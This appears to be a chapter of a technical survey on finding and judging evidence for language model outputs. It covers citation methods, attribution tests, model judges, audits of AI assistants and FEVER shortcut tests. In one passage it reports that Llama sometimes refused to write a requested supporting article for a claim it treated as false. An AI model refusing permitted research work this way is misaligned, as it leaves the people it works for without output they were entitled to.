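Passage A contains each word of the first query once. At eight words it is slightly shorter than average, so the formula multiplies each IDF by 1.089, giving a score of (2.99 + 4.56) × 1.089 = 8.22. Passage B is just as good as evidence but scores far lower because it doesn't contain "diameter". Adding the model's answer to the query moves the false passage, C, from second place to first.

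Dense retrieval could recover passage B. A neural network turns the query and every passage into lists of numbers, and it is trained to place texts with related meanings close together. The search then returns the passages nearest the query. The network needs training data and has to process the whole collection in advance. It is also harder to see why a passage ranked highly. Because A and C are about the same thing, a dense retriever may place them close together even though only one is true.

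Bohnet and colleagues compared BM25 with a dense retriever called GTR. When the search came before the answer, human raters found the answer fully supported in 65.5% of cases for the best dense system and 48.5% for the best BM25 system. When the search came afterwards, the gap was much smaller, with 55.6% for the dense system and 49.1% for BM25, probably because the later query included the answer and so gave BM25 more of the right words to match.

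### Searching before or after the answer

In Bohnet and colleagues' best post-hoc system, PaLM answered each question without searching. The system then joined the question and answer into one query, retrieved 50 Wikipedia paragraphs, and selected the highest-ranked one that contained the answer's exact words. The system scored 55.6%, ten points below the best system that searched first.

Part of that gap may come from the answers rather than the search. A system that retrieves passages before answering can take its answer from one of them, whereas a post-hoc search has to look for support for whatever the model wrote, right or wrong. PaLM's answers matched the reference answer for only 49.5% of the questions. Some of the others were correct but worded differently, but many were wrong. A search that found support for nearly every answer would therefore be a bad sign for someone who wants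 to catch errors.

Saxena and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2025, using four datasets. ALCE and LongBench-Cite contain questions with short and long source documents, and REASONS contains sentences from scientific papers that need a citation. The fourth is FEVER, whose claims they treated as statements in need of a citation. The generation-time methods wrote the statement and the citation together, while the post-hoc methods attached a citation to the fixed statement. The results are therefore not FEVER scores. Saxena and colleagues also list all of FEVER's claims, including the refuted ones, so a citation that matches the gold evidence may contradict the statement it is attached to.

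All the methods below use the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. "Plain retrieval" finds passages and prompts the model to cite them. CoT Citation also has the model write out its reasoning before citing, and CEG retrieves, attaches and verifies citations in repeated rounds. Each cell gives correctness, then coverage, in percent.

| Dataset | Plain retrieval, generation-time | Plain retrieval, post-hoc | CoT Citation, generation-time | CEG, post-hoc |
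|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 76.9 / 70.2 | 67.1 / 75.4 | 93.7 / 27.2 | 76.6 / 74.4 |
| ALCE | 31.9 / 34.0 | 34.0 / 62.0 | 20.5 / 37.2 | 42.2 / 74.8 |
| LongBench-Cite | 16.7 / 57.7 | 9.3 / 78.0 | 12.1 / 65.2 | 11.5 / 78.2 |
| REASONS | 28.2 / 80.2 | 27.2 / 81.4 | 27.2 / 97.0 | 25.9 / 98.9 |

Correctness is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Saxena and colleagues define coverage as the share of the correct citations that appear in the response, which sounds almost the same as recall. But CoT Citation has a recall of 88.1% and a coverage of 27.2% on FEVER, so the two must differ somehow, and this makes the coverage figures hard to interpret.

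Post-hoc methods had higher coverage on every dataset, but higher correctness only on ALCE. Saxena and colleagues conclude that generation-time citation is precise but covers little, and their evidence from FEVER is the 94% and 27% for CoT Citation. Plain retrieval at generation time doesn't fit this pattern, because its results on FEVER are close to those of CEG. The trade-off therefore seems to come more from CoT Citation than from citing at generation time.

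The paper also calls retrieval the main driver of citation quality. The FEVER results support this, with post-hoc correctness rising from 21.2% without retrieval to 67.1% with it. But on ALCE, the post-hoc method without retrieval scored 88.1%, higher than any other method in the table. The paper recommends post-hoc citation for high-stakes uses, but these results are too uneven to establish whether that is right. They also don't show whether readers would catch more errors. High coverage isn't enough to show this, because a program could achieve it by citing something for every statement, true or false.

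### When the search agrees with the answer

The moon example showed how a query that contains the prediction can favour passages that repeat it. Gao and colleagues found a real case, in which a model had written that Georgia is called the Peach State but California produces the most peaches. A search for that sentence found an article that agreed about California. RARR's question, "Which state produces the most peaches?", found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

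The search that agreed with the model scored better because the text then needed less editing. RARR's definition of support has the same bias. Gao and colleagues call it "permissive" because a claim counts as supported if any source supports it, however many others contradict it.

The choice of snippet can add to the problem. Bohnet and colleagues' program considered only paragraphs that contained the model's answer. When that answer was wrong, the program would usually exclude paragraphs that gave the correct one, which are the paragraphs the reader most needs.

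*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar risk in GopherCite, a model that answers questions from Google results, writing the answer first and then a word-for-word quotation to support it. Raters found 80% of its answers to one set of factual questions both plausible and supported, and 90% when it declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest. But a quotation can mislead even if a reader who checks it against its source will find it accurate. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it.

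On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit false answers, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. A truthful answer would have been hard to support with a quotation, because hardly anyone has written that Red Bull does not make people grow wings.

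### False claims that nobody has refuted

Wikipedia has the facts to refute FEVER's false claim "Telemundo is an English-language television network", but much real misinformation is like the Red Bull example. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) contrasts the Telemundo claim with the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Before fact-checkers investigated, no source stated that vaccine production would spare the sharks. They refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

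Glockner and colleagues studied how fact-checkers handled 75 false or mostly false claims. The fact-checkers refuted only 20 of them with evidence that directly contradicts the claim. For 49, they had to know where the claim came from to show either that its reasoning failed or that its source was unreliable, such as a satirical article. A search based on the claim's wording cannot establish this.

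Tests of automatic fact-checking can hide the problem when later fact-checks leak into the evidence, as some did in AVeriTeC. Glockner and colleagues found such leaked evidence for 69.7% of 16,244 misinformation claims in MultiFC, a dataset of real claims with search results. They trained a classifier on the search results alone and tested it on claims from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site. Its accuracy was 59.2% on claims with leaked evidence and 23.0% on the others.

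They also read the search results for 100 misinformation claims in which their program had detected no leak. Only 15 had refuting evidence that didn't come from a fact-check, while 40 had evidence that supported at least part of the claim. For 35 of those 40, the supporting page was misinformation, and the other five claims had become true after someone made them. While a false claim is spreading, the open web may therefore contain more support for it than evidence against it.

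A search that finds evidence against a claim may also find pages that support it. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, turned 3,180 fact-checked claims into yes-or-no questions and collected the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 found both supporting and refuting pages for 611 of the claims, about 19%. One was that Paul Pogba had retired from international football in response to President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. A BBC page and a page from Mehr News Agency, which a site that rates news sources flags as untrustworthy, took opposite sides. A program that shows only the best match could show either page.

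The searches took place in September 2024, after fact-checkers had checked the claims. Some of the refuting pages probably didn't exist when the claims first spread, so a reader at the time might have seen no conflict.

### Searching for the other side

The easiest remedy is to leave the prediction out of the query, as RARR's question about peaches did. A program can also search for the opposite of the claim, but the query needs to include the words that a contradicting page would use. Putting "not" in front of the claim helps little. In the moon example, BM25 would still match "moon", "diameter" and "5,000" and rank the false passage first.

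The HerO system from the AVeriTeC competition offers a way to find evidence for and against a prediction. It has a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim, then searches for documents that resemble the article. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, had Llama 3.1 write three such articles for each of 500 claims, one supporting the claim, one refuting it and one balanced. Only 42% of the documents found by searching with the supporting or the refuting article were found with both. Running both searches therefore produces a wider range of evidence than running either one alone.

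Searches with the balanced articles returned many of the same documents as searches with the refuting ones (56% overlap), so a query that looks neutral may still favor one side. Llama sometimes refused to write a supporting article for a claim it treated as false, so a system that depends on these articles could miss evidence for a surprising claim that is true. Bakke and Heggelund found that the final verdicts changed little whichever kind of article the system used, so the extra evidence may help a reader more than it helps the classifier.

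The imaginary articles should never be shown to the reader, because they can contain false details. For a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial, the supporting article cited a 2008 biography of Steve Jobs by Walter Isaacson, but that biography came out in 2011.

Another approach assigns each side to a separate searcher. Menick and colleagues suggest an adversary that looks for quotations against the answer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* similarly splits the reading of a fixed set of passages between two prompted roles. The "Advocate" must make the strongest case the evidence allows, while the "Challenger" must look for counter-evidence, missing qualifiers and errors of context without seeing the Advocate's reply. Neither may invent an opposing position, and both must return an empty list when there is no evidence. The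 written guidance for fact-checking agents in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) requires a search for counter-evidence and also covers when to stop searching and how to treat missing evidence.

Menick and colleagues propose that an adversary could also help with claims that no short quotation can support, such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher". The claim would stand if the adversary found no counterexample. This is reasonable for presidents, whose careers are thoroughly documented. But the claim about sharks would also have stood under this rule, because there was nothing for the adversary to find. How much a failed search should count depends on whether someone would have written down the counter-evidence if it existed.

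A program that finds evidence for and against a prediction can show readers both. Whether seeing both helps people catch wrong predictions is discussed later. A reader who sees one page for the claim and one against it may give them equal weight. Counting the pages on each side is no better, since unreliable sources can outnumber reliable ones.

Ge and colleagues tried several ways of taking the source into account. One removed pages from sources with low credibility before ranking. Another added a credibility score to each passage's relevance score, and a third gave the model a description of the source along with the passage. They report that source information, used well, made the answers more accurate. But each method depends on someone's ratings of the sources, and the first could remove the only page that has the facts.

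Human readers may need more than the name of the source. Ge and colleagues' annotators judged that 69.8% of the misleading sources the ratings site had flagged as unreliable were trustworthy. They rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral. A line about a publisher's record might help more than its name, especially if the name sounds like a newspaper's.

Dates are easier to understand. If each article had a date, a reader could see that the article naming South Carolina as the top peach producer was newer than the one naming California. Dates would also help with the five claims that became true after someone made them, because the supporting pages are newer than the claims. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* lists a date with each search result, which takes almost no extra work.

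None of this can produce counter-evidence that doesn't exist. For the claim about sharks, a program would have helped most by showing where the claim came from, so that the reader could judge the assumption behind it. Glockner and colleagues recommend more work on tracing claims to their origins. Until programs can do this reliably, reporting "no evidence found" with a list of the places searched is better than returning the closest match.

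## Judging whether the evidence supports the prediction

A passage can mention the same people, places and numbers as a claim without giving any reason to believe it. After a search returns a passage, a person or a program therefore has to read it alongside the claim and decide whether it supports the claim. These judgments often differ between people and between models.

### The "according to" test

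*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which annotators put "According to the source" in front of a system's sentence and judge whether the result is accurate. If it is, the sentence meets a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS).

In the paper's main example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers, "He was 25 years old." The annotator first expands the answer into a sentence that makes sense on its own, such as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released," which Rashkin and colleagues call an explicature. The annotator then checks this sentence against the source, which gives his date of birth as February 25, 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The source doesn't mention his age, but a reader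 can work it out from the dates, so the answer passes.

Annotators first see the answer and any earlier conversation, without the source, and decide whether they can understand everything in the answer. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at this step because annotators who can see it tend to forgive an ambiguous answer. Annotators see the source only if they understood the answer, and then decide whether it supports *all* of the answer. An answer fails if even one detail is unsupported, if the wording is misleading, or if context is missing.

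Five annotators judged each example. On the second question, their agreement across four datasets ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 and 1 mean the same as for kappa. By the end of the study, they took an average of 73 seconds to judge a conversational answer and more than four minutes to judge a news summary. Two of the paper's authors also rated 50 examples from each of two datasets, usually more strictly than the annotators. In one case, the annotators passed an answer saying that John Mayer had created a charity fund, but the authors did not, because the matching sentence in the source called him only "Mayer".

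The test separated systems that had the source from systems that didn't. Annotators found 87% to 88% of the understandable answers attributable when a fine-tuned model had read the source document, and 22% to 25% when it had not. Text written by people can also fail the test. Only 54% of the understandable highlights that journalists had written for CNN and Daily Mail articles were attributable to those articles.

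### Full, partial and merely topical support

A yes-or-no test gives the same result for a sentence with one wrong detail as for a sentence that is entirely invented. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, used three grades to judge answers from a competition for systems that retrieve passages and cite them in their answers. A passage gives full support if it backs all the information in the sentence, partial support if it backs some of it, and no support if it backs none.

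A passage belongs in the last grade if it is about the right subject but gives no reason to believe the sentence. A passage can also be on topic and contradict the sentence. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that the Taylor series is a finite sum, cited to a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The three-grade scale has no separate grade for contradictions.

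Two measures summarise the citations in a whole answer. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their sentences, and *citation recall* is the share of sentences that have the support they need. Suppose a model writes four sentences about the moon with five citations:

| Sentence | Citation | What the cited passage contains | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The moon is 3,475 kilometers wide. | A | The same width | Full |
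| 2. It is 384,400 kilometers from Earth on average and orbits every 27.3 days. | B | The distance only | Partial |
| | C | The orbital period only | Partial |
| 3. Twelve people have walked on it, the last of them in 1972. | D | The number of people only | Partial |
| | E | A description of moon rocks | Topical only |
| 4. Its gravity is about a sixth of Earth's. | None | | None |

*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) judges each citation separately for precision but takes a sentence's citations together for recall, and treats partial support as no support. If a citation counts towards precision whenever it backs part of its sentence, A to D count and E does not:

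precision = 4/5 = 0.80

For recall, sentence 1 passes, and so does sentence 2, because B and C together cover it. Sentence 3 lacks a source for the date and sentence 4 has no source at all:

recall = 2/4 = 0.50

The result depends heavily on the rules. If a citation had to support its whole sentence alone, only A would count and precision would fall to 0.20. Thakur and colleagues instead give 1 point for full support and 0.5 for partial, and to save money they judged only the first citation in each sentence. Here that means A, B and D, which earn 2 points:

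weighted precision = (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.67

weighted recall = (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.50

Sentence 2 now gets only half credit, even though its two sources cover everything in it. Uncited sentences lower recall but don't affect precision, so a system can score well on precision by citing rarely. One of the better entries in the competition had a weighted precision of 0.698 and a weighted recall of 0.445.

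### Entailment models as judges

Human judgment is too slow for most uses, so researchers often use a natural language inference (NLI) model instead. This classifier predicts whether a sentence follows from a given passage, contradicts it, or does neither. FEVER's three verdicts correspond closely to these three labels.

Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, compared eight automatic scorers with human labels. They measured each scorer by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen supported sentence above a randomly chosen unsupported one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives results for four of the scorers. MiniCheck is a model built to check claims against documents, and BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning without testing whether one follows from the other.

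| Scorer | Short answers (AttributedQA) | Long answers, long passages (LFQA) | Long answers, short quotations (HAGRID) | Short claims from Wikipedia edits (VitaminC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General NLI model | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| NLI model trained on FEVER | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| MiniCheck | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The general NLI model is the best of the eight on AttributedQA but close to guessing on LFQA. It is also the best on HAGRID, which has long answers too, so answer length can't fully explain the poor result on LFQA. LFQA's long passages may be the cause, but Ding and colleagues could not establish this. On a fifth dataset, ExpertQA, none of the eight scored above 0.62.

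Picking the scorer with the best average on other datasets doesn't solve the problem. When Ding and colleagues tried this on each of four datasets in turn, the chosen scorer fell short of the best one by 0.172 on average. They recommend checking any scorer against human labels from the kind of text it will score.

An NLI model is also usually given each sentence without its context. "He was 25 years old" doesn't follow from a passage about George Harrison unless it's clear who "he" is. The first step of the human test is meant to catch this problem.

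### Language models as judges

A language model can process the whole answer, and a prompt can give it much the same instructions that a human annotator receives. In Ding and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on four datasets, and its score did not drop sharply on LFQA. However, it cost about a hundred times as much as the other scorers and returned no usable score for 15% of the examples.

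Such judges vary widely in how often they agree with people. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* reports that its judge, Qwen3-80B, matched the authors' labels in 81% of 200 cases. In the TREC competition, which used three grades, GPT-4o and the human judges gave the same grade in 56% of cases when the humans worked from scratch. Agreement rose to 72% when the humans saw GPT-4o's label first, but some of that rise may come from people deferring to the label.

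GPT-4o was more lenient than the human judges. Of 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages, it found no support in 1,211, while the humans found none in 2,338. Its typical mistakes were also lenient. It gave partial credit to passages that only shared a theme with the sentence, missed unsupported details at the end of a sentence, and confused similar terms such as "police" and "security specialists". A user who relies on this kind of judge will see too many citations marked as good. GPT-4o did better at comparing whole systems, and its ranking of the 45 entries was close to the human ranking (a correlation above 0.79).

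The human judges made mistakes too. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-judge 537 of the disagreements. Among those from the first condition, this person sided with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the original human judge in 31%. Some judges had overlooked support in the middle of a long passage. Others seem to have relied on memory. One rated a sentence about Taylor Swift dating Harry Styles after Conor Kennedy as fully supported, although the passage did not mention Styles. Because only disagreements were re-judged, these results don't show that GPT-4o is the better judge overall, but they suggest that human error is part of the reason agreement was only 56%.

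Adding a second model as a check is of limited help. In Ding and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83) but only moderately with people (about 0.47). *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a majority vote of models has the same weakness, since nothing ties the vote to the right answer. It also lists known faults of model judges, including a preference for their own output and sensitivity to length. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) adds that the order of the options can affect a judge's choice.

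### Noticing that something is missing

Partial support is the hardest case for judges, and the one where a missing word can matter most. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) tested whether fact-checking models can detect when evidence is insufficient. They took claims that three models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) had all judged correctly from complete evidence, removed a sentence or phrase from that evidence, and ran the models again. Human annotators decided whether the remaining evidence was still sufficient.

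For example, suppose the claim is that Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay for *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence still shows that he revised the screenplay, but not how much. The model should then change its verdict to "not enough information".

In 1,000 cases where all three models classified the remaining evidence as sufficient, the annotators found that necessary information was missing in 430. When all three models classified the evidence as insufficient, the annotators agreed in 972 cases out of 1,000. The models were therefore much more reliable when they classified evidence as insufficient than when they classified it as sufficient. Atanasova and colleagues chose equal numbers of cases from each pattern of model agreement, so 43% is not the error rate for ordinary claims.

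The models detected a missing date 63% of the time but a missing adverb only 21% of the time. They did especially poorly when a whole sentence was missing from a chain of evidence. On HoVer, a dataset whose claims need facts from several articles, the annotators found a gap in 156 of the 200 cases where all the models classified a shortened chain as sufficient. The researchers suspect the models based their predictions on the wording of the claim or on facts learned earlier. Extra training on incomplete evidence raised their scores on this test by up to 17.8 points and their ordinary fact-checking scores by up to 2.6.

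These models are small by current standards, but newer systems still have the same difficulty. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* cites later work in which large models answered when the context was insufficient and they should have abstained. It also notes that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on claims with too little evidence or with conflicting evidence. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out that a claim can be true even when the available evidence is insufficient to settle it. A judge that has prior information that the claim is true must disregard it to report that the evidence is insufficient.

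### Explanations that cite evidence

Fact-checking systems increasingly write a paragraph to justify a verdict, with a citation after each key sentence. In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024) tested whether such citations were accurate. They gave language models 100 political claims with their verdicts and evidence, and had the models write explanations. For each explanation, they removed the citations to one passage, showed annotators that passage, and asked them to pick the sentences that should cite it. If the citations were accurate, the annotators should choose the sentences that originally had them.

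GPT-4 did best, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.74 when it had selected its own evidence and 0.63 when people had. When GPT-4 was the annotator and checked every passage instead of one per claim, its explanations scored higher with evidence chosen by people (0.67) than with evidence it had chosen (0.60). GPT-4 tended to select more passages than people did, and longer sets of evidence offer more chances for a mistake.

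Xing and colleagues also counted the explanations that were accurate throughout, using a cutoff of 0.6 on the F1 score. The result depended on which model was the annotator. Of the explanations GPT-4 wrote with evidence chosen by people, 31% passed when GPT-4 was the annotator, 66% when GPT-3.5 was, and 19% when Mistral was. Xing and colleagues preferred GPT-4 as the annotator because its choices were closest to those of the human annotators. Language models in general were closer to people than NLI models were, probably because they could read each sentence in context.

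An explanation can also affect the judge. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied systems in which one model proposes an answer with a written rationale and a second model, the verifier, decides whether the evidence supports the answer. For 400 questions that require several facts, they kept the evidence and answer fixed and showed the verifier no rationale, the original one, a harmless paraphrase, or a version with a factual error.

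Adding a correct rationale changed the rate at which the verifier found support by at most three percentage points, though 14% of individual judgments changed on one of the three datasets. Factual errors in the rationale had a much larger effect. When the prompt told the verifier to check the rationale, an error changed 34% to 55% of its judgments about support. When the prompt asked only whether the evidence supported the answer, an error still changed 10% to 22%, while a paraphrase changed 0% to 2.5%.

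Most of these changes were from "supported" to "not supported", which isn't always a mistake, because a judge should object to an error in the explanation if the user will read it. But a single yes-or-no judgment doesn't show whether the answer is wrong or only its explanation. When Zhang and Wu asked for separate judgments on 100 questions, the verifier marked the answer as supported in 84% to 90% of the cases with a corrupted rationale, but accepted the answer and rationale together in only 9% to 12%.

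The verifier also missed some errors. Human auditors confirmed that 42 rationales were corrupted, and the verifier still accepted the output in 16 of these cases. In 13 others, it rejected a correct answer because of the bad rationale. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, was much less sensitive to corrupted rationales and changed only 2% to 8% of its judgments, perhaps because it worked out the support from the evidence itself.

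The safest design for a judge is to have it compare the evidence with the answer before it sees any explanation, and then judge the explanation separately, because a wrong explanation can seriously mislead the judge and a correct one adds little. Zhang and Wu found such errors in 11 of 100 ordinary rationales, where nobody had planted them.

### Audits of deployed systems

The best-known early audit is Liu, Zhang and Liang's *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). Human judges checked answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied (citation precision). All four products have since changed or closed, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

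Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, tested seven language models on 800 medical questions. A language model judged the citations, and doctors checked its work. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported.

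In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, in 31% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%.

The percentages for search, medicine and news can't be used to rank them, because the audits count different things. A whole response is fully supported only if every statement in it is, so if each statement in a ten-statement response independently had a 95% chance of being supported, only about 60% of responses would be fully supported. The news audit also counts answers with no source as sourcing problems. Newer models have since replaced those tested in the 2025 audits, so these audits are better evidence of what can go wrong than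 of how often it goes wrong now.

### Supported and still false

A claim can pass any of these tests, or receive FEVER's "supported" verdict, and still be false. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality out of their test, and the evidence may be one-sided.

A source can also be out of date, like the article that named California as the top peach producer. The AIS definition fixes the time at which a reader interprets the sentence, but it doesn't require the source to be up to date.

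Sentences can mislead when put together even if the evidence supports each one. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole news summaries because a summary can place two accurate statements from an article in the wrong order. Suppose an article reports that a company's shares fell in March and that its director resigned in April. A summary that reads "The director resigned. The company's shares fell." contains two supported sentences, but most readers would wrongly conclude that the resignation came first.

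## Testing whether a fact-checking model used its evidence

FEVER contains the false claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers." A system might answer "refuted" and show the sentence "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons." The verdict is right and the evidence is good, but its classifier may have ignored the sentence. Most FEVER claims that contain "did not" are false, so a classifier that had learned only this pattern would give the same verdict whatever sentence it was given.

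To find out whether the sentence made a difference, someone has to change the input and see whether the verdict changes too.

### Guessing the verdict from the claim

The simplest test is to leave out the evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on FEVER's claims alone. It got 61.7% of the verdicts right, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the same verdict. NSMN, the classifier in the system that won the 2018 FEVER shared task, was given evidence as well and scored only about 8 percentage points higher than BERT.

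To find the cause, they ranked the two-word phrases in the claims by local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log [p(l | w) / p(l)]

Here w is a phrase and l is a verdict. The logarithm is large when the phrase makes the verdict much more likely than usual, and multiplying by p(w, l), how often the two occur together, keeps rare phrases from dominating the list. "Did not" had the highest score for "refuted". Refuted claims contained 83% of its occurrences in the training set and 90% in the development set. FEVER's annotation interface had discouraged the use of "not", but "yet to", "failed to" and "unable to" predict the verdict just as well.

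World knowledge might also help a claim-only model do well. Schuster and colleagues tested this with InferSent, an older model. It scored 57.3% with pre-trained word vectors, which carry some world knowledge, and 54.1% with random vectors, so this knowledge seems to explain only a small part of the result.

*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports similar figures for RoBERTa, a stronger model. RoBERTa scored 61.50% from the claim alone and 88.93% with evidence. Without the "not enough information" claims, the scores were 79.09% and 92.24%. Evidence helps RoBERTa on average, but these scores can't show which verdicts depended on it. A model may use the evidence even when it could have guessed the verdict from the claim alone.

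The paper attributes FEVER's problem to the way annotators made up the claims, and considers it worse than the biases in real claims. But real claims have the problem too. On two datasets of real claims, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, RoBERTa did better when given only the claim than when also given the accompanying text, although that text isn't evidence in FEVER's sense.

### The symmetric test set

Schuster and colleagues then built a test set on which the shortcut fails. For each original claim and its evidence, they wrote a new claim and new evidence that state a contrary fact but have the same verdict. Combining the old and new sentences gives four pairs:

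| | Evidence: Tim Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Tim Roth is an American actor and director |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor | Supported (original pair) | Refuted |
| Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor | Refuted | Supported |

Each claim and each piece of evidence appears once with each verdict, so the wording of either one alone doesn't help predict the verdict. A classifier has to compare the two to be right more than half the time.

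The full set has 956 pairs, made from 99 supported and 140 refuted originals. Two people labelled 285 of the pairs without seeing the intended verdicts and agreed with them in 94% of cases, so the invented sentences seem clear enough. These are the accuracies of three classifiers trained on FEVER, with "not enough information" left out of both columns:

| Classifier | FEVER development set | Pairs generated for the symmetric set |
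|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

All three fell by 23 to 28 points, to a little above the 50% expected from guessing. The test is harder because the researchers picked originals that NSMN had classified correctly. If NSMN had based one of those verdicts only on the claim's wording, it was bound to be wrong when the evidence was reversed.

Stored knowledge may also contribute to the fall. Some of the new evidence is false, and a model that learned during training that Tim Roth is English may rely on that instead of the evidence that he is American. This is still a failure, because a fact-checker should follow its source. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019. A system given her updated Wikipedia page should change its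 verdict, regardless of what it learned earlier or how often "failed to" appears in false claims.

Changes to training can weaken the shortcut. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to training claims whose verdict was unusual for their wording, such as true claims containing "did not". This raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric pairs from 58.3% to 61.6% but lowered it on the development set from 86.2% to 84.6%. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) used a claim-only model to identify what the main model should not learn, and the better of its two methods raised accuracy on the pairs by 9.8 points. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports the resulting accuracy as 66.25%, so the model was still wrong on about a third of the pairs.

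These models are all small and old, so their exact scores are a poor guide to current systems. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) concludes that developers of fact-checking applications shouldn't test them on FEVER alone, and that still seems sound.

### Removing the rationale

The symmetric set shows how often a model fails to follow its evidence, but a user usually wants to know about one verdict. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed two tests that work on a single prediction. It also collects seven datasets in which people have marked the rationale for each label. Its version of FEVER keeps only the supported and refuted claims.

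*Comprehensiveness* measures how much the model's confidence falls when the rationale is missing. *Sufficiency* measures how much it falls when only the rationale remains:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

In both formulas, x is the full input, r is the rationale, and x \ r is the input without the rationale. The model's original prediction is j, and m(·)ⱼ is the probability it assigns to j. A rationale that the model relied on should have high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, *low* sufficiency. A low sufficiency score means the model remains nearly as confident when given only the rationale. A negative comprehensiveness score means the model became more confident when the rationale was removed.

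Suppose a classifier receives the claim about Magic Johnson and two sentences. Sentence A, about his 13 seasons with the Lakers, is the proposed rationale. The table gives made-up probabilities that three hypothetical classifiers assign to "refuted". The claim is always included in the input.

| What the classifier relies on | A and B | B only | A only | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A (B is irrelevant) | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
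| The words "did not" | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Either sentence (B repeats the fact in A) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

For the classifier that relies on sentence A:

comprehensiveness = 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57

sufficiency = 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04

These are good scores for a rationale. For the classifier that relies on "did not", comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02 and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.91 = 0.01. This sufficiency score is also good, but it doesn't show that the classifier used the evidence, because the claim alone would have kept the probability high. Sufficiency therefore has to be read together with comprehensiveness.

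Even together, the two scores can mislead. The classifier in the last row uses the evidence, but it also scores 0.02 and 0.01 because either sentence can replace the other. Removing all the evidence distinguishes the two classifiers, since the probability then falls by only 0.02 for the one that relies on "did not" and by 0.59 for the one that relies on either sentence.

Many explanation methods give every word a score instead of selecting a rationale. For these, DeYoung and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the falls in probability. On FEVER, the average was 0.212 for words ranked by LIME (explained below) and 0.034 for words ranked at random. It was only 0.037 for words ranked by attention, the weights that a model uses to combine information from different words. Highlighting the words with the most attention may therefore give users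 almost no information about what this classifier relied on. DeYoung and colleagues still describe how to measure faithfulness as an open question, and later work supports their caution.

### Are deleted inputs a fair test?

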